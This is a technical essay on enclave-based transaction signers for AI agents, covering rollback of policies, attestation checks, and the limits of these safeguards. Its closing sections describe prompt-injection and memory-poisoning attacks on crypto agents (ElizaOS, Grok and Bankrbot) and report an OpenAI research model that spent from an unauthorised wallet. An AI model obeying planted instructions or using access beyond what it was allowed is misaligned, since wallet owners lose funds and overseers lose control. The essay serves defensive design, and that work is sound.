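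Turnkey's defence is to date each signed record and reject records above a maximum age. As Esler explains in *Yesterday never dies*, a company may leave its policies unchanged for years, so Turnkey had to keep re-signing valid records to stop them from expiring. With tens of millions of records, these refreshes made up most of the notarizer's work. Turnkey therefore added a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose single top value, the root, depends on every record. Turnkey now needs to refresh only the signature on the root. An enclave accepts a record that has a recent date or belongs to a recent version of the tree.

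Because this rule accepts a record that either has a recent date or is in the tree, an old policy still works for a period after the company replaces it. Turnkey updates the tree in the background, so enclaves have to accept a new record by its date until the tree includes it. But a record that the company replaced a minute ago may also have a recent date. If the finance director removes the supplier at noon, the host can still use the morning's record until it passes the maximum age or, if it is in the tree, until the last root that includes it expires. Esler doesn't say how long either limit is.

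An attacker who controls the host when the policy changes might be able to extend this period. The refresh operation in Turnkey's paper takes a record with a valid signature and returns the same record with a new date. The paper doesn't mention any check for a newer version, and the notarizer stores no history it could use for one. The host could keep refreshing the old record, and perhaps also leave the new one out of the tree. The running system may well have protections that Turnkey hasn't described, but the published design defends much better against someone who restores an old backup than against someone who has controlled the host since before the change.

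### Spending counters are harder than policies

A maximum age works well enough for a policy that changes once a month, but a spending total changes with every payment, so a copy can be out of date within seconds. Suppose the treasury has limits of 5,000 USDC per payment and 20,000 USDC per day. If the host supplies the morning's total of zero with every request, each payment looks like the first of the day. To prevent this, the maximum age would have to be shorter than the time between two payments.

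The daily spending and frequency limits in MetaMask's reference design have the same problem. The totals have to come from outside the enclave, and MetaMask doesn't explain what stops the host from supplying old ones.

Even an honest host can undercount spending. Privy's *Stateful policies* describes a spending cap that updates its total only after the service has signed, so several simultaneous requests can all pass before any of them counts. Under the treasury's limits, an attacker who got the agent to send fifty requests at once could obtain signatures for 250,000 USDC. Privy recommends these caps for "disaster prevention", such as stopping a runaway script, not for strict enforcement. It suggests combining them with lower per-transaction limits and a rate limit on requests. The rate limit would help against a manipulated agent only if it were outside the agent's control.

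Privy's instructions for a daily USDC cap list two more gaps. The total doesn't include payments through `eth_sendTransaction`, which signs a transaction and also sends it to the network. And if the contract interface in the rule is wrong, the engine can't decode the amount and counts the payment as zero. Failed transactions do count, because Privy adds the amount when it signs and doesn't subtract it if the transaction fails on-chain.

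A stricter signer would add the payment to the total and save the result before releasing the signature. Chu and colleagues make the same point about the password program. If the program checks a guess before saving the new count to disk, an attacker can crash it between the two steps and get another guess without restoring anything.

### Monotonic counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only increase. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the usual procedure. Whenever the program saves its data, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the host supplies data with the number 41 and the counter is at 42, the data is old and the program rejects it.

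A crash can produce the same mismatch. If the machine fails after the counter reaches 42 but before the new data is on disk, the latest data on disk is numbered 41. The program can't distinguish this from a dishonest host supplying old data, so it has to stop or risk accepting old data. The counter also normally belongs to one machine, which is awkward for a cloud service that moves programs between servers. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes adding the old value to the new machine's counter as an offset, but the owner then has to trust the migration software too.

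Speed is another limitation. *CRISP* (2024) describes the counters Intel offered on some processors as impractical because of their performance and usage limits. Counters in trusted platform modules, the small security chips in many computers, are also slow and wear out fairly quickly. *CRISP* favors a type of flash storage with a built-in counter, which is faster and lasts much longer.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reduces wear on the counter by increasing it when the program starts instead of at every change. The program's stored version number stays behind the counter while the program runs and catches up only at a proper shutdown. If the host restores an old database, the numbers don't match and the program exits. A crash has the same effect, so somebody has to intervene. The method also requires running only one copy of the program at a time, since two copies could each approve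 a full day's spending, but a service with millions of wallets would probably need many copies.

These counters would be hard to add to a signer like Turnkey's. AWS's list of what Nitro hardware provides to an enclave includes randomness and time, but not a durable counter.

Sometimes the owner wants to restore an old policy. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) handles this by giving the restored data a new, higher number. If the finance director reinstates last month's whitelist, the signer should treat it as the newest version. The host still can't reinstate an old whitelist by itself.

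### Keeping a reference somewhere else

Ripple's custody product, which also separates a trusted notary from an untrusted database, records the latest database version number in an "anti-rewind file". The notary rejects a database whose version doesn't match the file. If the file is lost, the notary stops all changes until a designated person has checked a backup offline and signed a statement that it's valid. The file's signatures, which Ripple says make it tamper-proof, can't show that it's the latest version. The protection therefore fails if an attacker who restores an old database can also restore the matching old file.

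Copies on several machines can keep the service running through an attack. Chu and colleagues' system recovers from a rollback as if it hadn't happened, whereas only detecting one still lets the attacker cause an outage. The system copies disk writes to other machines and restores the missing data from there. It slowed most of their tests by no more than 19%, but an email workload that constantly forced data onto the disk slowed down much more. The system is for TEEs that run a whole virtual machine with a disk, so it wouldn't work directly in a Nitro enclave, but it could protect a database running in that kind of virtual machine.

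A blockchain can also hold the reference. The owner would publish a hash of the current policy in a contract, and the enclave would accept only a policy that matched that hash. The enclave would have to read the chain through the host. *Enclave Architecture*, a design document for Crypto.com's blockchain, has each enclave run a light client, a small program that follows the chain by checking the validators' signatures. This makes it very hard for the host to forge a block.

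The host can still withhold new blocks, so the enclave would also have to check the latest block's timestamp against a trusted clock and reject the block if it is more than a few minutes old. Even then, an old policy would remain usable for a few minutes. Every update costs a network fee and takes effect only after the chain confirms it. That's reasonable for whitelist changes but expensive for a total that changes with every payment.

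### Why not use a hardware security module?

A hardware security module, a dedicated device for keys, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to an enclave. Ripple notes that such devices typically erase their keys when they detect tampering. A module also has durable storage, so it can keep its keys and settings through a restart without fetching them from the host.

Most modules, however, offer only general cryptographic operations. To sign an Ethereum transaction, a server sends the module a 32-byte hash and receives a signature. The module can't recover the transaction from its hash, so it can't apply a function whitelist. The company has to run the policy check on the server instead, and anyone who takes over that server can get the module to sign anything.

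Some modules let customers load their own code, which could decode contract calls and apply a policy inside the device. The customer would have to write and maintain a parser and a policy engine for specialised hardware, and replace them whenever transaction formats change. An enclave can run ordinary software, which makes this work much easier, but the signer then depends on the host to store its record of past decisions.

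## What must attestation prove before anyone relies on the signer?

The treasury company sees only a network service that accepts requests and returns signatures. An ordinary server with the key in a plain file would return the same signatures. Remote attestation provides the evidence that distinguishes an enclave from such a server. It must link genuine hardware to a known program, that program to a key, and the key to a particular decision, because an attacker can substitute something of their own wherever a link is missing.

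### The attestation document

A program in a Nitro enclave can request an attestation document from the hypervisor, the Amazon software that separates the enclave from its host. The hypervisor fills in the measurements and signs the document, so the program can't set its own measurements. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists the document's other contents, including the time, a set of certificates and three optional fields that the program fills in.

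The measurements are in numbered platform configuration registers, or PCRs. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes the main ones:

- PCR0 is a hash of the whole enclave image.
- PCR1 covers the Linux kernel and the files that start it.
- PCR2 covers the application.
- PCR3 is a hash of the IAM role assigned to the host, which is a named set of permissions in an AWS account. The role's full name includes the account number, so the same image gives a different PCR3 in another customer's account.

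Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gives the formula for PCR0:

```
PCR0 = SHA384( 48 zero bytes + SHA384( kernel + boot command + file archives ) )
```

PCR1 uses only the first file archive, and PCR2 uses only the later ones. Nothing marks where one part ends and the next begins, so someone could move bytes from the start of the second archive to the end of the first without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommended checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well. The image's build notes aren't in any of the hashes, so a verifier shouldn't rely on them.

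AWS's description of PCR2 doesn't fit Turnkey's enclaves, because their image contains only QuorumOS, a small operating system, and the application is loaded after it starts. With a single archive, PCR0 and PCR1 cover the same bytes and PCR2 is a hash of empty input. The sample values in Turnkey's *QuorumOS* fit this, with PCR0 and PCR1 identical. (Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) instead lists PCR1 and PCR2 as identical, which looks like a slip.) The parser, policy engine and signer can therefore all have the same PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, and a verifier who checks only those values can't tell which application is running.

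The optional fields identify the application. QuorumOS sets `user_data` to the hash of its manifest, a file that contains the application's hash, its start-up arguments, the expected PCR values and the people who may approve it. It sets `public_key` to the public half of a temporary key pair, which Turnkey calls the ephemeral key. The third field, `nonce`, is for a random number chosen by the verifier, but QuorumOS didn't use it in January 2025.

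The hypervisor signs whatever the program puts in these fields, so they are only as reliable as the program. Suppose an attacker runs genuine QuorumOS in his own AWS account with a malicious application. If that application can request attestation documents itself, it could obtain one containing the hash of Turnkey's manifest and its own key. PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 would be correct, but PCR3 would be wrong because the account is different.

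Newer versions of QuorumOS also tie the temporary keys to extra registers, PCR16 for the setup key and PCR17 for the key the application uses afterwards. Trail of Bits explains in a later post in its series that a program can lock such registers so that nobody can change them.

### The certificate chain

The attestation document contains a certificate for the key that signed it. That certificate is the last in a chain that starts at Amazon's root, with each certificate's key used to sign the next certificate. The root is valid until October 2049, and AWS publishes its fingerprint so that verifiers can recognise it. AWS tells verifiers to turn off revocation list checks, so they have no standard way to learn that a key in the chain has leaked. The main protection is that certificates expire, and AWS tells verifiers to check that every certificate in the chain is currently valid.

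Turnkey records one attestation document when each enclave boots. Customers who check a document after one of its certificates has expired must use the date in the document instead of the current date. That's reasonable for an archive, but it would let somebody who obtained an expired enclave key backdate a false document.

The whole chain depends on Amazon, which holds the attestation keys and runs the machines. If Amazon is dishonest or an attacker takes over its signing keys, a valid document proves nothing. Trail of Bits contrasts this with Intel's older SGX enclaves, where Intel holds the attestation keys and a separate cloud company runs the machines.

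### The verifier's checks

AWS's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* specifies how to check the document's format, certificates and signature. The remaining checks depend on the application. For an enclave like Turnkey's, a sensible order would be:

| Check | What an attacker can do if the verifier skips it |
|---|---|
| Compare the root certificate with a trusted copy of Amazon's | Create his own root and sign any document |
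| Check that every required field is present, with the right type and size | Send a malformed document that the verifier's software may misread |
| Check each certificate's signature, dates and permitted uses | Add a certificate for his own key to a genuine chain |
| Check the document's signature | Edit the measurements in a genuine document |
| Compare PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 with the expected values | Run his own program in a genuine enclave |
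| Compare PCR3 with the expected role | Run the right image on a host in his own account |
| Check the nonce and the time | Reuse a document from an enclave that has shut down |
| Hash the manifest and compare it with `user_data` | Run his own application on genuine QuorumOS |
| Match `public_key` to the key in use | Forward a genuine document, then answer with his own key |

The check on each certificate's permitted uses is easy to overlook. AWS requires the last certificate in the chain to be for signing data and the others for signing certificates. Without this check, anyone who obtained one enclave's key could issue certificates for any number of fake enclaves.

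Enclaves in debug mode have PCRs that are all zeros. A developer who tests in this mode might copy the zeros into the verifier's list of expected values, and the verifier would then accept any program that anyone ran in debug mode. A verifier should reject all-zero PCRs even if they match its list.

A nonce only works if it's unpredictable and the verifier uses it once. With a one-byte nonce, an attacker with temporary access to a genuine enclave could collect an attestation document for each of the 256 values and answer any challenge later. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave enforce a minimum nonce length and that the verifier also check the timestamp.

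The last check in the table prevents a relay attack. An attacker between the treasury company and the signer could pass on a genuine document, which would satisfy every other check, and then reply to the company in the signer's place. If the company encrypts its messages to the key in the document, the attacker can't read them.

### From the measurement to the source code

PCR0 is 48 random-looking bytes, so to learn anything about the program's behaviour, somebody has to read its source code, compile it and check that the result has the same measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. Most builds aren't, because the output can depend on the time, folder names, library versions and the number of processor cores. The differences are usually harmless, but in a compiled program they're hard to tell from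 malicious ones.

Trail of Bits couldn't reproduce some of Amazon's own components. It compared the prebuilt files on an AWS machine with the copies in Amazon's public repository and with its own build from the published source. The kernel on the machine matched the one in the repository, but Trail of Bits' build differed, probably because of the configuration. The start-up program and the driver that communicates with the hypervisor had different hashes in all three places. Trail of Bits didn't find tampering, but it concluded that users must either reverse-engineer the files or trust them. An image that includes these files has a stable PCR0, but an outsider can't trace that value to source code.

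Turnkey developed a Linux distribution called StageX to fix this. StageX starts from a program of under 200 bytes, small enough to check by hand, and uses it to build successively larger compilers. According to Turnkey, every build of its enclave software is identical byte for byte. Outsiders can test this by repeating a build, which is unusual for a vendor's security claim.

AWS suggests that Turnkey's customers compare the PCR values with those of a locally built QuorumOS. This checks only the operating system, so the customer must also rebuild the policy engine and compare its hash with the one in the manifest. Turnkey mentions a public repository of known-good values, but comparing against those values only confirms that Turnkey deployed what it published.

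The reviewer also needs a reliable way to get the measurement. Amazon's `describe-eif` command computes measurements from an image file, but Trail of Bits found that it interprets the file differently from the hypervisor. A malicious image could therefore appear to have one measurement during review and have another when it runs. Trail of Bits recommends building the image from source, or running it and getting the measurement from the hypervisor.

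A reproducible build also doesn't improve the source code. If nobody reads the code, it can contain a back door and still produce the same hash for everyone who rebuilds it.

### Releasing the quorum key to a checked enclave

Turnkey's operators make this comparison before they give a new enclave its quorum key. One group of operators approves manifests and another holds shares of the key, though a person can belong to both. In the example in Turnkey's paper, a manifest needs approval from two of three people, and the key needs shares from three of five. The process has four steps:

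1. The host starts QuorumOS and sends it the application, the manifest and the approvals. QuorumOS checks the application's hash and counts the approvals, then generates a temporary key pair.
2. Each shareholder requests an attestation document. He compares the measurements with those of his own build, and `user_data` with the hash of a manifest he has reviewed.
3. He encrypts his share to the temporary key, so the host can deliver it but not read it.
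4. The enclave combines the shares into the quorum key and starts the application.

According to AWS, each operator builds the software independently. If the operators instead copied the expected measurement from the engineer who prepared the release, all their approvals would depend on that one engineer's word.

Collecting shares by hand is too slow for a cloud service that constantly replaces machines. Turnkey therefore lets a running enclave check a new enclave's attestation and manifest, then forward the quorum key to it. Turnkey requires new shares from people if the membership of either group changes. But enclaves with the same quorum key can run different versions of an application. In the two-of-three example, two manifest approvers could apparently get the key into a new version without any shareholder examining it. If so, the approvers' review matters more than the number of shareholders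 suggests.

### From the code to a policy decision

Turnkey calls the attestation document, manifest and approvals together a boot proof. It links a temporary key to the application in one enclave but doesn't show what the application later did. To show that, the application signs a message with the temporary key, and Turnkey calls the signed message an app proof.

A signature from the quorum key doesn't identify the code that produced the message, because many enclaves share the key and may be running different versions. For that purpose, QuorumOS generates a new temporary key in each enclave and never exports the private half.

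Turnkey tells verifiers to check the app proof's signature, check the boot proof, confirm that both proofs contain the same key, and interpret the message. It adds a fifth step "for full independent verification": comparing the application's hash and the PCRs with trusted values. This step is essential because without it, an attacker could run their own application on Nitro and produce a matching pair of proofs with any message.

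Turnkey describes an example application in which the user's browser verifies proofs by checking the app proof's signature and matching that proof's key to a boot proof the browser fetches. If the browser does nothing else, the user still has to trust whoever supplied the boot proof, which the proofs should make unnecessary.

The most relevant app proof for the treasury company is the policy-outcome proof. The sample that AWS published contains the company's identifier, a time, the result `OUTCOME_ALLOW` and three digests:

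| Field | What it probably covers |
|---|---|
| `decisionContextDigest` | The request and the facts used to judge it |
| `organizationDataDigest` | The company's record, including its users and policies |
| `parentOrganizationDataDigest` | The same record for the organisation above it, if there is one |

The second column is a guess based on the names, because neither AWS's article nor Turnkey's page on proofs defines exactly which bytes go into each digest. A verifier needs that definition to recompute the digests.

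With the definition and a copy of the company's record, the finance director could check which version of the policy the engine used. Suppose he removed a supplier at noon and the engine approved a payment to that supplier at 12:20. If the organisation digest matches the morning's record, he has evidence that the engine used an old policy. This check would expose the rollback attack only afterwards. An auditor without the record could still compare the digests of two decisions to see whether the engine used the same data for both.

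The proof reveals neither the whitelist nor the transaction, which the company may well prefer because its suppliers and payments are confidential. An outsider who has only the proof learns that a particular program approved some request from the company, but can't tell whether the policy was strict or allowed everything.

The policy engine's approval doesn't prove that the signer acted properly. The verifier also needs the data behind the decision digest, to connect a proof to a payment on the blockchain, and the signer's boot proof, to establish that the signer's code requires an approval. Even a collection of valid proofs can be incomplete, because someone who signs with a stolen copy of the key leaves no proof. The treasury company should therefore start from the payments on the blockchain and look for a proof for each one.

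The sample also shows why the format needs documentation. Its time field, `timestampMs`, contains 1758909116. This is a date in January 1970 if the value is in milliseconds, as the name implies, but 26 September 2025, presumably the intended date, if it is in seconds. A verifier that rejects old proofs would reject this one if it read the value as milliseconds.

### Two places for the whitelist

A whitelist can be part of the enclave image, so that PCR0 covers it. ZeroCopy Systems, a company that sells a signer for agents, describes this design. The enclave loads its rules from a configuration file at boot, and changing a rule requires rebuilding the image. Anyone with the source and the rules can then compute the expected PCR0, and a single comparison covers both. (ZeroCopy's contract rule restricts addresses, not functions, so it wouldn't be enough for the treasury.)

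But every edit to the whitelist changes the measurement. If the treasury company added a supplier, it would have to rebuild the image and restart the signer, and everyone who checks PCR0 would need the new value. That's reasonable for an agent that uses one exchange and never changes, but it would be tiresome for a company that adds suppliers every week. Outsiders also need the complete whitelist to reproduce PCR0, so the company couldn't keep its suppliers confidential from them.

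The host can try to use an old whitelist by starting an old image, which is still genuine. To prevent this, whoever releases the key must stop accepting the old image's measurement.

Turnkey keeps the policy outside the image, in the company's signed record, so an administrator can change it without restarting anything, and thousands of customers can use the same enclave. However, the boot proof does not change when an administrator edits the policy, even if the edit removes every restriction. The boot proof shows that the enclave runs a policy engine, but a customer needs the policy-outcome proof to check which policy the enclave applied.

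A compromise would be to load the whitelist at start-up, put its hash in one of the extra registers and lock that register before accepting requests. PCR0 would then identify the program, and the extra register would identify the whitelist. Changing the whitelist would require a restart but not a new build, and verifiers could approve the program and whitelist separately. The company would still have to tell verifiers which whitelist hash was current.

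### Key release by a cloud service

A company that ran its own enclave could use AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) instead of a group of operators. KMS holds a master key in hardware security modules. The company stores its wallet seed encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with the master key. When the enclave starts, it sends KMS the encrypted data key and an attestation document. KMS checks the document, decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with the public key in the document, so only the enclave can read the reply.

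The company sets the required measurements in the master key's access policy. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes conditions on PCR0 and on any other register. If the policy requires one of these conditions, KMS rejects any request without a valid attestation document. The conditions cover decryption and the generation of keys and random numbers, but not signing. If the company wants this protection, the enclave therefore has to fetch the wallet seed and sign transactions itself.

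KMS doesn't make all the checks in the table above. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) reports that KMS ignores `nonce` and `user_data` and accepts documents up to five minutes old. For an enclave like Turnkey's, if the only condition were on PCR0, KMS would release the key to any application running on QuorumOS, because it doesn't check the manifest hash. Turnkey uses its operators instead of KMS. Another designer could put the application's hash in a locked register and add a condition on that register.

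An attestation document isn't tied to a particular KMS request either. A hostile host can copy one and use it with other requests for five minutes. It can't read the replies, but it might confuse the enclave by passing it the wrong reply. The host can also replace the stored data. If it has permission to encrypt with the master key, it can give the enclave a wallet seed that the attacker already knows. The attacker could then spend any company money sent to addresses the enclave creates from that seed. Trail of Bits recommends removing that permission after setup and attaching a label to each encrypted item so that the enclave can detect a swap.

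The access policy can also allow decryption outside the enclave. In an example from Trail of Bits, one policy statement allows decryption only by an enclave with the right PCR0. A second lets any role in the account use the key if the role's own permissions allow it, although it appears to give full control only to the account's root user. An insider could then decrypt the seed without touching the enclave, and the enclave would still pass attestation.

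Outsiders need to check the access policy as well as the code. The enclave can include a hash of the expected policy and check the real policy against it before using the key. The company must also forbid everyone, including itself, from changing the policy, or an insider could change it after the check. That makes updates difficult, because each new version of the enclave has a new PCR0. A condition on PCR8, the hash of the certificate that signed the image, would permit updates, but it would also accept every old image signed with the same certificate. AWS's support staff can also restore a default policy if a customer asks, and Trail of Bits knows of no public log that would reveal such a change.

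### Checking attestation on-chain

A contract can check an attestation document too, so that other users of the blockchain don't have to trust a company's report that the check succeeded. The *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator* contracts do this for Nitro. A full check uses about 63 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, if the contract hasn't seen any of the certificates before. That is about 3,000 times the 21,000 gas used by a plain payment of ether. Users can split this work by verifying the certificates in separate transactions. Like AWS's own procedure, the contracts don't check for revoked certificates.

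Checking an attestation for every supplier invoice would cost too much. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* proposes a wallet contract that would accept either an attestation with each transaction or a signature from a listed enclave key. With the list, the contract could check the attestation once, record the enclave's public key, and then check only ordinary signatures. Listed keys should expire or be removable, because otherwise the contract would still trust them after someone found a bug in the enclave's code.

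The contract also has to store the measurements it accepts. Someone has to update them when the program changes, and whoever can do that can authorise a different program. The blockchain makes each change public, which is an improvement on a private setting at AWS, but someone still has to read the source code and rebuild the software.

### Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine from its host. The processor maker's keys authenticate the measurements, so a customer who rents such a machine from Amazon or Google can check the hardware without relying on the cloud company's signature. The cloud company still has physical access to the machine.

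The measurements also differ. TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four more that software can extend during startup. SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement, which may cover only the firmware unless the designer makes the firmware check everything it loads. A verifier who relied on that measurement alone could make the same mistake as one relying on PCR0 for Turnkey's application. Both systems give the program a single 64-byte field for its own data, so the program usually has to hash the nonce and the public key together.

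Attestation reports from systems such as Intel TDX include version numbers for the processor's security firmware, and the verifier has to decide which versions are recent enough. For TDX, this requires current data from Intel as well as the report. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes a caching service that operators can install to supply that data. If a verifier skips the version check, an attacker can use a genuine processor with a known security hole. Nitro has no equivalent check, because Amazon maintains the hardware and firmware, and customers have to trust Amazon to install updates.

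### A correct measurement of a faulty program

Attestation identifies the code an enclave is running but doesn't show that the code is correct. An enclave running the policy that used `any()` where it needed `all()` would pass every check in this section and produce a valid policy-outcome proof for a 90,000 USDC theft. ZeroCopy Systems uses a machine-learning model in its enclave to score transactions for risk, and says PCR0 makes the scoring logic verifiable. A verifier can use PCR0 to confirm which model is running, but not whether the model recognises fraud.

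The measurements also describe the program as it was at start-up. If an attacker exploits a bug to take control of the running program, PCR0 stays the same. Trail of Bits advises treating the compromise of any component in an enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave. In a QuorumOS enclave, the attacker could presumably use the temporary key to sign false app proofs, and these would match the genuine boot proof. Because the enclave has no permanent storage, restarting it would remove the attacker, but they could get back in through the same bug.

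## What is still guaranteed when the agent has been manipulated?

Attestation can show the treasury company which program holds its key, but nothing about the agent that sends the requests. An attacker who has manipulated the agent can make it request any signature. The arrangement still guarantees, but only guarantees, that every signature made with the key is on a message the policy accepts.

### The conditions

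This guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

- The enclave is intact, so nobody can read the key or alter the program while it runs.
- The enclave's code is correct. A parser that reports the wrong recipient breaks the guarantee without any attack on the hardware.
- The policy is the one the company intended, in its current version. A rule that says `any()` where the author meant `all()` fails this condition, and so does last month's supplier list.
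- No other route to the key exists, such as an exported copy or permission to sign bare hashes.

The guarantees hold whether the agent is honest, mistaken or under someone else's control. The company doesn't need to know which, and this is the main attraction of the design.

The guarantee covers the messages the enclave signs, but not their consequences. A permitted call to a whitelisted contract may have effects that the policy's author didn't expect. A manipulated agent can also leak what it reads in the company's email, or ignore genuine invoices so that the company pays late. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a system that checks a proof before it lets an agent act. The paper proves that the constraints hold at every instant, even for an adversarial agent, but leaves as a separate question under what conditions this makes the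 world safe.

AWS's article about Turnkey, co-written by Turnkey's technology chief, states that "even a fully compromised agent runtime cannot exfiltrate funds outside the policy envelope." This is correct if the four conditions hold. It applies to a complete takeover as well as a misleading invoice, because either way the attacker can only send requests with the agent's credential. But the article supports the claim by describing the design, and reports no test in which an attacker controlled the agent.

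The claim also leaves open how much the policy permits. If the policy checks only the USDC contract's address and the `transfer` selector, an attacker could take the entire balance without violating it.

The guarantees also require that the compromised runtime hold no credential more powerful than the agent's. If the agent runs on the finance director's laptop, where the director is logged in as policy administrator, an attacker who takes over the laptop may be able to rewrite the policy. Algithami calls this correlated failure, in which the agent, the policy engine and the signer fail together or share credentials, and ranks it as the most dangerous class.

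Any other keys the agent can reach are also a risk. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app in June 2026. The model needed to pay fees on an Ethereum test network, failed to get free tokens, and used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but a strict policy on one key would not have prevented this, because the model spent from a wallet that nobody had authorised it to use.

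### The confused deputy

When the agent follows instructions in an invoice, the enclave becomes a confused deputy too, because it uses its authority over the money at the agent's request.

Suppose a listed supplier bills the treasury company 4,000 USDC every month. One month the invoice is genuine, and the next month a thief who has taken over the supplier's account sends a false one for the same amount. The agent requests a `transfer` of 4,000 USDC to the same address both times, and the two transactions differ only in their serial numbers. The policy's result depends only on the transaction's contents, so either both payments are approved or both are rejected. Better hardware or a more careful parser wouldn't help, since the enclave receives no data that distinguishes the genuine payment from the fraudulent one.

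To distinguish them, the signer would need another input, such as a purchase order signed by someone other than the agent. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proposes something similar for wallets in general, in which the wallet would take the person's mandate as an input and could refuse a payment at the moment of signing. Such a check would block payment of an invoice for goods nobody ordered, but not payment to a thief who bills for a real order before the supplier does.

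Agents seem unlikely to become immune to manipulation any time soon. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep instructions separate from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between its owner's instructions and the contents of an email. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

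He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and limiting those tools with fixed rules. A function whitelist is one such rule. He also cites a suggestion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The treasury company could apply this by handling each supplier's invoices in a separate session, with a credential that can pay only that supplier. A malicious invoice from one supplier then couldn't cause a payment to another, as long as the sessions shared no memory.

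A second language model could review each request, but it can be misled too. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the user's task and the decoded calls, and asked it to allow or deny the calls. It prevented 35 of 60 attacks. It missed two of the five cases in which the agent tried to pay an invoice to an attacker, while a fixed list of recipients stopped all five.

### Experiments on manipulated agents

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework for crypto agents. ElizaOS already kept private keys away from the language model. The researchers connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a request to send 0.001 ether to their address. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money, even though the key never leaked.

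Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to obey it stopped this simple attack. The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from all its channels in one database and included them in later prompts. A message on Discord planted a false record of past transfers. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

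Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reports that ElizaOS's creator replied that administrators can require validation before an agent pays. Patlan answered that this wouldn't help, because the false memory redirects a transfer that a real administrator has ordered. A recipient whitelist in the signer would block the redirected transfer, because the signer would check the address in the transaction, not who requested the transfer. Patlan and colleagues suggest such a list but didn't test one.

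On a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks, ordinary prompt injection almost never succeeded against the strongest model tested, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Training a smaller model to resist false memories cut their success rate from 85.1% to 1.7% on simple tasks, or about 2 attacks out of 121. That's a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

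These models are now old, and newer ones do better. Ghosh ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model, 12 of them with planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a contract that claimed to move funds to another chain. An allowlist blocked the deposit. Ghosh had told the models that they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents outside such tests within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

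In May 2026 an attacker hid a command in a post on X and got the chatbot Grok to repeat it in a public reply. Bankrbot, an agent that trades on users' behalf, treated the reply as an instruction and sent about $200,000 of tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, 80% of the money was returned. The transfer was possible because the wallet contained a membership token that gave it wider permissions, so an enclave enforcing those permissions would have signed it. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* adds that the attacker had sent the token there himself, which would mean that a stranger could widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a token.

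### What the checks add to a protected key

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) separate the benefit of protecting the key from the benefit of checking requests. They tested agents that sign documents using hardware keystores, such as hardware security modules. They didn't test contract calls or a TEE, so their numbers don't transfer directly to a blockchain signer, but the problem has the same structure.

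The design puts several checks in front of the keystore. Only registered agents can open a session, which expires and allows a limited number of signatures. Fixed rules then restrict which tools the agent can use. An operator who already knows which document the agent should sign registers its hash before the agent reads anything, and the system rejects any document with a different hash. A language model also compares each request with the user's original instruction. If the operator hasn't registered a hash, a person has to approve the signature.

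The researchers planted instructions in files that the agents read, such as an order to sign a different contract. They used three models and told them to follow all instructions, which made the agents easier to manipulate than a sensible deployment would be. Each model did 48 trials with the protections and 48 without:

| Attack | Trials per mode | Succeeded at baseline | Succeeded with all protections |
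|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document before the main task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All attacks | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

With no successes in 144 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the protected success rate reaches up to 2.6%.

The overall baseline of 18.1% combines two set-ups. In the key-theft trials, the agent could read the key from an ordinary file. In the other 108 trials, the key was behind the keystore's interface and only the checks were off, and attackers still got 18 unwanted signatures. The 22.2% for substitute documents is the most useful number here because it measures how often manipulation worked when the key was safe from copying.

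The percentages depend heavily on the choice of models. Sambrook and Sovio excluded a fourth model from the total because it followed only one of 48 planted instructions. Including it would have reduced the baseline to about 14%. The injection trials ran on a software keystore emulator, and a physical security chip was used only for compatibility and speed tests. This matters little for the hash comparison, which uses the same code in both cases.

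The language-model filter could be defeated, so the guarantee rests on the fixed checks and human approval.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments, with the operator fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The treasury company could do this for rent, but not for an invoice whose amount it doesn't yet know, and reading those invoices is the agent's job. A whitelist is a looser version of the same commitment. The company fixes a set of acceptable calls in advance instead of a single call, and a manipulated agent can choose any call in that set.

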